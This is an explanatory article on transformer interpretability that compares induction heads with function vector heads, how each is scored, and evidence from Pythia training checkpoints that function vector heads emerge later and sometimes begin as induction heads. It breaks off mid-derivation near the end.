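# How function vector heads emerge after induction heads during training

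## Induction heads, function vector heads and how each is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which select earlier tokens to read from and write what they read into the current position. Researchers have identified two kinds of head that let a model use patterns in its prompt. An induction head copies from earlier text: if the current token has occurred before, the head raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. A function vector head (FV head) carries a representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital, when the prompt contains examples of that task.

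Both kinds of head are relevant to in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example of the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which a model answers "Yellow". Copying alone would not produce that answer, since "Yellow" is not in the prompt.

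During training, induction heads appear before function vector (FV) heads, and some heads score highly as induction heads before they become FV heads. Learning to copy might therefore be a step towards learning to infer tasks, or it might happen earlier only because copying is easier to learn. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how researchers identify each type of head, and they define the two types in quite different ways.

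### What an attention head reads and writes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads in the terms that most later work uses. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back into it. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions, by reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's.

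A head does this with two sets of weights. The query-key part compares the current position (the query) with each earlier position (the keys) and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which add up to 1. The output-value part determines what the head writes once those weights are fixed. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) gives the whole operation in one line:

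$$\text{head}(\mathbf{x}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{x} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)\mathbf{x}\,W_{OV}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds one row per token, $d_h$ is the width of the head, and $M$ is a mask that stops each position from attending to later tokens. The terms inside the softmax determine where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it moves from there. Because the two are separable, even a complete description of a head's attention leaves out what the head contributes to the prediction.

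Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then $\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$, where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. An experimenter can therefore replace one head's output, leave the layer's other terms unchanged, and measure the effect on the prediction. Ablation works this way, replacing a component's output with zero or an average.

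### The two-step induction circuit

In a text of the form "A B ... A", where A and B stand for any two tokens, the pattern suggests that B comes next. A single attention head cannot easily make this prediction. From the second A, it could match the first A because the tokens are the same, but it needs to attend to the B that follows, and the vector at B initially encodes only B, not the A before it.

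The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers to predict B after the second A in a sequence A B … A. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it, and so writes into B's residual stream that A came before. In the later layer, the induction head matches the current token, the second A, against this information and attends to B. Its output-value part then raises the score of the token it attends to, which makes B a more likely continuation. Elhage and colleagues describe this as computing the key from tokens shifted one place back. The circuit needs two attention layers, and they found no induction heads in models with one.

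The circuit does not depend on which tokens A and B are. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined also copied tokens, but only to places where the copied token was plausible in ordinary text. Induction heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens. When the current token had not appeared earlier, the heads attended to the first token of the text and contributed little, a default that researchers call an attention sink.

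Induction circuits can be wired in different ways. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces one in a two-layer model whose matching information runs mostly through the first layer's MLP, which a minimal induction head does not need. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads form at the same time as a sharp gain in in-context learning. Because large models offer many more possible routes for the matching information, the paper defines these heads by their behaviour rather than their weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying).

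The test uses random tokens so that only the repetition can guide a head's attention. On ordinary text, a head could attend to the right token merely because it looks like a plausible continuation. The definition is also deliberately narrow. Olsson and colleagues suspected that in large models the same heads also match tokens more loosely, pairing a token with a similar earlier one, such as its translation in another language, and predicting something similar to what followed. If they are right, copying and task inference are less distinct than the definitions imply.

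### The induction score

The score that later studies of training use puts a number on the first of those two properties. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens and repeat them once, which gives a sequence $r_1 \dots r_{50}\, r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$. Write $\alpha(x, y)$ for the attention weight that a head places on token $y$ while the model processes token $x$. The head's induction score on the sequence is then

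$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha(r'_i,\, r_{i+1})$$

For instance, at the seventh token of the second copy, the formula counts the attention to the eighth token of the first copy, because induction would predict that token next. Yin and Steinhardt average over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, so the result lies between 0 and 1. A head with a score of 0.5 sends, on average, half of its attention to the token induction would copy.

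The induction score does not measure copying, so a head that attends perfectly would score high even if it wrote something unrelated to the token it attends to. However, Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score too, especially those with the highest prefix-matching scores. This correlation among the heads they measured may not hold throughout training.

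Scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, which is about twenty heads in the largest Pythia model they studied (1,024 heads) and one in the smallest (48 heads). Under this rule some heads always count as induction heads, however low their scores, so the scores themselves matter as well as the ranking. The scores also depend on how the test is set up. Olsson and colleagues remark that some heads that matched prefixes on real text got oddly low scores on random sequences without a start-of-text token.

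### Task vectors and function vectors

Two groups reported in October 2023 that a model's activations hold a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Hendel and colleagues called theirs a task vector. They gave a model several examples of a task, followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and an arrow, and saved the activation at the arrow in one middle layer. Then they ran the model on a different query with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation in that layer with the saved one. They used a dummy query so that the saved vector could not already contain the answer to the real query.

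Across 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms, plurals and capitals, this procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, they reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples showed a different task from the vector's. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the inserted vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two other pairs of tasks, its answers were correct for the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time.

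According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model has formed a task vector when it performs nearly as well with the vector inserted as it does with examples, and better than it does with neither the vector nor examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began from a similar observation. They averaged the activation at the last token over many antonym prompts and added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, the model then produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They next looked for the attention heads that supply the information. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few selected heads, whereas a task vector is the whole activation at one position and layer, whatever produced it. A function vector therefore attributes the effect to particular heads,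 which researchers can then track through training.

### The FV score, step by step

The selection starts with clean prompts. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect prompts with ten correct examples and a query, keep those that the model answers correctly, and average the output of each head $a$ at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a(p)$$

Because the queries differ from prompt to prompt, the average keeps what the prompts have in common and does not contain the answer to any particular query.

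Next come prompts with shuffled labels. The inputs stay the same, but each now stands beside a random output, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. While the model processes such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, the experimenters replace the output of one head with its clean average and record the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

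The mean of this difference over prompts and tasks is the head's FV score. Todd and colleagues call it the average indirect effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shuffled prompt reads "France → Lima, Peru → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Italy →", and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.30. Inserting one head's clean average raises the probability to 0.37, a gain of 0.07. On a second shuffled prompt, about Kenya, the same insertion raises the probability of "Nairobi" from 0.22 to 0.27, a gain of 0.05. The head's mean effect on the capitals task is therefore 0.06. If its mean effect on the antonyms task is 0.02, its FV score over the two tasks is 0.04.

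The highest-scoring function vector head in GPT-J reached about 0.053, and the highest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 only about 0.037. A single head among hundreds or thousands rarely changes the answer much by itself, but the top heads together have a much larger effect. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J and added the result to the model's activations. On six tasks, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. They counted only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten good examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

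Yin and Steinhardt use the same score, averaged over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. Heads can also be chosen in other ways. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors from the difference between a head's output and a mean-field prediction, without searching over interventions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the causal search from examples to other kinds of task prompt.

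### An attention pattern against a causal effect

The induction score measures where a head attends, as a share of its attention. The FV score is the change in the probability of the model's answer when an experimenter changes the head's output, and it can be negative. Because the scores have no common scale, an induction score of 0.5 and an FV score of 0.05 may both be exceptional, and the two can be compared only by a head's rank on each.

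The two scores also depend on different parts of the network. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so its score reflects the earlier layers as well as its own weights. An FV score also reflects the later layers, because the head's output has to pass through them before it affects the answer. Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector in the early or middle layers worked well, while adding it in the last layers had almost no effect. If the vector simply raised the scores of certain output words, it should have worked in the last layers too, so they conclude that it triggers computations in later layers.

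If a head writes a usable representation of the task early in training but later layers do not yet respond to it, its FV score will be close to zero. When the score rises afterwards, the head, the later layers, or both may have changed. The rise therefore shows when the head and the later layers begin to work together, and the head may have been ready sooner.

A head can nevertheless score high on both measures. In GPT-J, three of the ten heads with the highest FV scores also had high prefix-matching scores, of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31. On prompts with examples, the top ten mostly attended from the last token to the outputs of the examples. Literal induction would produce much the same pattern, because the arrow that ends the prompt also appears in each example, followed by an output. But several of the ten did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. During training, a head could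 in principle keep attending to the example outputs but switch from writing the token itself to writing something about the task. This makes a transition from induction head to FV head plausible, but does not show that any head makes it.

### Two measures of in-context learning, and two kinds of task

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two measurements. The first, few-shot accuracy, is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples; Yin and Steinhardt use ten. The second, token-loss difference, compares the model's loss on late and early tokens in ordinary text. Loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct next token, and it usually falls as the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and call the result an in-context learning score. Yin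 and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction, so that a higher number means a larger improvement, and recommend the name "token-loss difference".

Olsson and colleagues chose their measure because it does not depend on a selection of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate particular behaviours. A long document repeats names and phrases, so a head that only copies can make later tokens easier to predict, but it cannot help the model name a capital city that the prompt never mentions. Evidence that induction heads improve this measure is therefore weak evidence that they improve few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads and removing function vector heads affected the two measures differently.

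In an abstractive task, the model must produce an answer that the prompt does not contain, such as a capital, an antonym or a translation. In an extractive task, it must select the answer from the query, such as the last item of a list, the one fruit among several animals or the person named in a sentence. Copying could plausibly contribute to extractive tasks, once something else has determined which item to copy. Todd and colleagues ranked their heads on abstractive tasks alone, but the resulting function vectors also improved GPT-J's accuracy on extractive tasks.

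### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

To find out when heads formed, researchers need to compute both scores on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a suite of models for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and one trained on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so data order cannot explain a difference between two sizes.

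Training ran for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or about 300 billion tokens in total. Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2.1 billion tokens and step 16,000 to about 34 billion. Yin and Steinhardt used the versions trained on deduplicated text, which has 207 billion tokens, so training covered that text about one and a half times.

Every Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, while the other suites that Biderman and colleagues compared had at most 30. One Pythia checkpoint is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step. The models processed about a billion tokens between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so if induction heads and function vector heads both formed in that stretch, the checkpoints can't be used to tell which formed first.

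## The 2022 finding that induction heads and in-context learning appear together

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations on the saved checkpoints.

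Most of the 34 models were small, with one to six layers, and some had MLPs while others had only attention. The researchers trained each small model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints, one about every 50 million tokens. The six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, so the detailed evidence comes from the small models.

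### The induction phase change

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed until training ended. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.) The jump occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Prefix-matching scores show that induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit.

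Olsson and colleagues call this joint appearance the phase change. It is visible in the overall training loss as a small bump, where the loss briefly falls faster than before or after. Most new abilities change this loss far too little to see, because it averages over all tokens.

The models' predictions changed where copying from earlier text would affect them. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

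Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause, and Olsson and colleagues suggested one. The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models than for the small ones, because each full-scale checkpoint came after twice as much training as the one before, and the whole window spans only one such doubling. The researchers found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing, although the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' window. Some of the small models went through the same change when retrained on books alone.

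A constant gap of 0.4 nats after the window also does not mean that the mechanism stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so maintaining the same gap below it may take additional mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, adds that an algorithm can persist while different components take over carrying it out.

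### Moving the transition by changing the architecture

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn and checked whether in-context learning moved with it. The modified models, which they call "smeared key" models, do without the previous-token head by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the head compares the current token with the token before position $j$ but still reads from position $j$. Induction requires this, so a single layer can then perform it.

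One-layer models with this modification went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Modified two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified ones with the same training. Olsson and colleagues describe the same shift for deeper models, but they present only modified models with one and two layers.

This is better evidence than timing alone. If some separate development produced both the induction heads and the jump at the usual time, making induction easier should not have moved the jump. The one-layer result also counts against the suggested common cause, since a one-layer model has no heads in different layers to combine. Barez and colleagues also contrast this experiment with ablation. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, whereas smeared keys affect how the circuit forms and so provide evidence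 about how the ability arose.

The experiment shows only that induction is enough to produce a large gain in small models. Olsson and colleagues accept that larger models may also use other mechanisms, or may switch mechanisms later in training.

### Firm claims for small models, a hypothesis for large ones

The researchers ablated heads only in the small models. For each ablation, they ran the model once and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention fixed at the recorded values. This isolated the effect of each head's output from its influence on where other heads attend. An induction head, for example, kept attending to the right token even when the ablated head was the previous-token head it relied on.

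In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating most of the other heads increased the difference, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction benefits more from context. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head also disturbs the MLPs that receive its output, and the effects of separate heads are no longer additive.

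Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models is partly that their curves look like those of the small models, and partly that a few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than literal copying. One of these heads handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct category, even when no words matched. It was also a strong induction head, with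 a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on repeated random tokens.

That head does something close to task inference, but the digit it needed was already in the prompt, so a loose match followed by copying would be enough. A second head, active in translation, is more like the function vector heads described earlier. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, and the researchers guessed that later layers have to process its output further. They presented these heads as anecdotal examples. They also raised the serious alternative that large models can contain many other combinations of heads, which might form during the same period of training and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

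### What determines when induction heads form

If induction heads matter for what a model learns next, it helps to know what sets their timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). They added six Pythia models, and for each model located the step at which the highest prefix-matching score begins its steep rise. A formula with two variables fits these steps well:

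$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

In the formula, $U$ is the number of training steps, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context size. The correlation between predicted and observed points, counted in tokens, was 0.986. Varying the number of parameters from 50 million to 7 billion made no significant difference. For Pythia's batch and context size, the formula predicts that the rise starts near step 390, after about 0.8 billion tokens.

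Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before induction heads begin to form by about 23%, but each step covers twice as many tokens, so the model reads about 55% more text first. With a larger batch, induction heads therefore form earlier in steps but later in tokens. The formula also has a limited range. The small models of Olsson and colleagues used a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step. For these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion. That context is four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and the slow rise in the learning rate may also have contributed to the delay.

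Batch and context size cannot produce induction heads unless copying from earlier in the context helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues separate two properties of a text, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

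The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text, varying the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs. Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. In natural text, more repetition made the scores rise faster without significantly changing when the rise began.

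The abrupt change does not seem to come from special text at that point in training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 2026 study of which training samples shape a model's components, replaced influential samples from the period when induction heads form with influential samples from earlier or later in training. Influential samples from every stage promoted induction heads better than random samples did, and the heads kept developing even when the study masked 95% of the samples in that period.

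Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, approached the timing mathematically. Their model has two attention layers and no MLPs. It reads $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. Under idealised conditions, including weights that start at zero, they prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model. In their experiments just three of these grew substantially, and together the three make up an induction head:

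- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label whose item matches.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label it has retrieved.

With everything except these three held at zero, training followed almost the same course, slightly faster. For that reduced model, Muşat and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. Before the model has learned where to attend, its attention returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up a share of roughly $1/N$ of that average, so there is a weak incentive to output it, and $\gamma$ emerges after a time proportional to $N$. Learning to match items depends on a second signal that is just as diluted, because the untrained first layer passes only a trace of each item to its label. The two dilutions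 multiply, so the incentive for $\beta$ shrinks as $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, $\alpha$ follows quickly. The total time is

$$t = \Theta(N^2)$$

which means that, for long contexts, twice as many pairs take about four times as long. The proof assumes that all items and labels are orthogonal to one another, that the repeated item always comes from the last pair, and that training follows the exact average gradient. The order is informative all the same: in this model the output half of copying comes before accurate attention, so a score based on attention alone would miss the first stage.

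A longer context makes induction heads appear after fewer training steps in language models but delays them in the minimal model. The results may differ because a longer stretch of natural text contains more repetition and gives each training step more tokens to learn from. The minimal task always has exactly one repeated item, so extra pairs only add wrong answers to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a conflict with another synthetic study. They also saw signs that very long contexts delay induction heads in language models, though they consider the cause unsettled.

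### Predicting later tokens and inferring a task

The smeared-key experiment and the ablations both measured in-context learning as token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues did not test whether a one-layer model that had gained induction could also name an antonym or a capital city after a few examples. Their measure also has nearly the same value for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. It therefore largely fails to capture any improvement in inferring tasks that comes with size. A later experiment that left copying out of the training loss indicates that the measure mostly reflects copying.

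The work on timing leaves the same gap. Changing the batch size can make induction heads form earlier or later, and if copying is a step towards task inference, few-shot accuracy should shift with them. Aoyama and colleagues measured attention and copying on repeated sequences, but left open whether models that form induction heads earlier have different in-context abilities at the end of training.

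## The Pythia study: function vector heads appear later, and some begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt measured how much few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference depend on induction heads and on function vector (FV) heads. They then tracked both kinds of head through the training of the Pythia models. Their curves for individual heads are the main evidence that an induction head can turn into an FV head.

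### Two mostly separate groups in finished models

The study begins with 12 finished models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each model, Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score, and counted the heads that were in both groups. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common. In the other five, the shared heads made up 5–15% of each group.

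These percentages represent very few heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 15% means three heads. Four of the 12 models have 144 heads or fewer, so each group contains at most three heads. A single shared head would give these models an overlap of a third or more, so all four must be among the seven models with none. The lack of overlap between such small groups is weak evidence that they work differently. The larger models are more informative. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 2%. The models with some overlap exceed that, but their overlap is much lower than expected if a single mechanism produced both scores.

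The two types of head look more closely related when compared by rank. In most models, the FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads rank similarly high on FV scores. Randomly chosen heads would average about the 50th percentile. Yin and Steinhardt preferred ranks to a correlation across all heads because a long tail of heads scores low on both measures. That tail is also a reason for caution about the ranks, since a head can outrank 90% of the others on induction and still do little of it.

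Induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and FV heads are slightly deeper. This might mean that FV heads compute something more abstract, though Yin and Steinhardt call that interpretation speculative. A head stays in the same layer throughout training, so if all FV heads were former induction heads, they would have to come mainly from the deeper induction heads.

To check whether the selected FV heads carry a task, Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from them and added these vectors while the models processed prompts with shuffled labels for 40 tasks. This restored most of the accuracy that the models reach with correct examples, except in Pythia 2.8B. In Pythia 70M, however, every head's FV score was within about 0.005 of zero, and the researchers suspect that the model is too small to form FV heads. The cutoff still selects one head in this model, but it may not be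 an FV head.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter in the finished models by replacing the outputs of 1–20% of the heads with their averages and measuring few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, but the difference shrank as they removed more heads. The percentiles above suggest that this happened because removing the top 10% of induction heads also removes many FV heads. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it a great deal. In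 the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Token-loss difference, however, worsened more when they removed induction heads than when they removed FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

The exclusion rule affects how to interpret earlier ablations. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that removing even a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. On language tasks, the models then benefited little from the examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt propose that these losses came from heads that score high on both measures. This is plausible, but Yin and Steinhardt tested different models, and pattern tasks may rely on copying more than their tasks do.

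These ablations all test fully trained models. If a model had relied on induction heads early in training and later replaced them, ablating them at the end would have as little effect as if it had never needed them. The ablations therefore show what few-shot accuracy depends on after training, but tracing how that dependence developed requires checkpoints saved during training.

### Step 1,000 and step 16,000

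Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores at eight checkpoints for each of the seven Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they selected that checkpoint's top 2% of heads and averaged their scores. In all seven models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, or less than 1% of training. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, or 11% of training.

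The induction score rises sharply and then levels off or declines slightly, while the FV score climbs gradually from about step 16,000 until training ends. Yin and Steinhardt take this to mean that the FV mechanism is more complex than induction and needs longer training.

Eight checkpoints give only rough dates for these events. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from step 16 to step 143,000, each would come at nearly four times the step of the one before. Other work dates induction differently. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of its rise at about 0.8 billion tokens in Pythia, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) places it at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B. All of these dates are well before 34 billion tokens, so the order does not depend on which one is right. The agreement among the seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because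 they were all trained on the same text in the same order. But outside the Pythia suite, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) also found that FV heads emerge later than induction heads.

In every Pythia model, few-shot accuracy began to improve at around the time the induction heads appeared, before the FV heads did, and kept improving gradually until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the initial gain and FV heads the later ones. This is plausible for some of their tasks. In sentiment classification, for instance, the prompt already contains the words "positive" and "negative", so a model that copies a label from the examples will often be right.

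The early gain could have other causes. The model is also learning vocabulary and facts at that stage, and either could raise its accuracy without changing how it uses the examples. Heads that carry task information might also have been active already, with effects too weak to stand out in the FV score. Removing the induction heads from an early checkpoint, such as step 4,000, would help separate these possibilities, but the published ablations were done on finished models.

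### Why the FV score may lag behind the head

A head's FV score can stay low because later layers do not yet respond to its output, or because the model has not yet learned the answers. If the model has not learned that Rome is the capital of Italy, no head can score high on that prompt, however well it represents the task of naming capitals. The induction score does not depend on whether the model has learned such facts.

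More precisely, one head's average output can seldom restore more than the model loses when the labels are shuffled. A fairer measure of the head itself would be the share of that loss which it restores:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{S_{FV}}{P_{\text{correct examples}} - P_{\text{shuffled examples}}}$$

where each $P$ is the average probability of the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at an early checkpoint these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.06. A head that restores a quarter of the difference has an FV score of 0.01. At a late checkpoint the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30, and a head that again restores a quarter scores 0.05. Its FV score has grown fivefold although its share of the work is unchanged.

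The score also depends on the choice of test in fully trained models. Todd and colleagues used only abstractive tasks on which the model beat a simple baseline, and their highest-scoring head in Llama 2 7B reached about 0.047. In Yin and Steinhardt's plot for the same model, every head scores below 0.02, probably in part because they used a wider mix of tasks.

This weakens the argument based on the gradual curve. The FV score could rise slowly because the mechanism takes long to learn, or because the mechanism formed early and the model slowly learned more answers. The second explanation accounts less easily for the whole delay, because few-shot accuracy was already rising from about step 1,000. The models could therefore answer some of the prompts long before step 16,000, and a fully formed FV head should have had some measurable effect on those prompts.

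### Heads that start with induction

Averages over the top 2% of heads cannot show whether the same heads are involved at both times, so Yin and Steinhardt plotted both scores across the checkpoints for each head that finished training in the top 2% on either score. Many of the heads that ended as strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training. These scores rose at about the same time as those of the heads that remained induction heads, and reached similar levels. Later, they gradually fell while the heads' FV scores rose. The paper's main example of this shift is head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B.

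It is unclear how many FV heads begin as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt say "many" in the text but "some" in their table of findings. They also acknowledge that other FV heads had low induction scores throughout training.

Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head. The heads that finished as top induction heads had low FV scores at every checkpoint. They count this one-way pattern as evidence that induction heads are an early form of FV heads. Much of the pattern, however, follows from the order of emergence. A head making the opposite change would need a high FV score first, and FV scores began to rise only after induction scores had levelled off, so the change could have happened only after that point. The pattern does still show that no FV head became one of the top induction heads in the remaining 89% of training.

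Because the plots include only heads chosen by their final scores, they show how many FV heads had been induction heads, but not how many early induction heads became FV heads. A head with a high induction score at step 1,000 but low scores on both measures at the end does not appear. For example, if a model had 60 heads with high induction scores early on, and 12 of them were among its 20 final FV heads, then 60% of the FV heads would have begun as induction heads, but only 20% of the early induction heads would have become FV heads.

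Even so, an early induction head in this invented example would be far more likely than the other heads to become an FV head, since only 8 of the remaining 964 did. This association could arise without induction preparing a head for its later role. Heads in the middle layers might be well placed for both roles, or a head whose initial weights happen to suit reading from distant tokens might come to perform whichever role the model learns first.

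The fall in the induction score is weaker evidence than the rise in the FV score. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* finds that strong early induction heads in Pythia 1B and two other models often lose the induction pattern, and some may become attention sinks. A falling induction score therefore does not by itself indicate that a head has switched to a better way of inferring tasks.

### What would have to change inside a head

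Neither score shows which weights change when a head moves from one group to the other. The following account is an inference from how attention heads work, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test it.

Todd and colleagues put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, and end the prompt with a final "A:". Suppose the examples give the capitals of France, Peru and Japan, and the query is Italy. At the last colon, an induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier colons. If it matches the colon alone, it attends to the countries as well as the capitals, because a colon comes before both. If it matches "A" and the colon together, it attends only to the capitals, the same positions that GPT-J's strongest FV heads attend to.

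If the head divides its attention equally among $n$ outputs, it writes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_{i}\,W_{OV}$$

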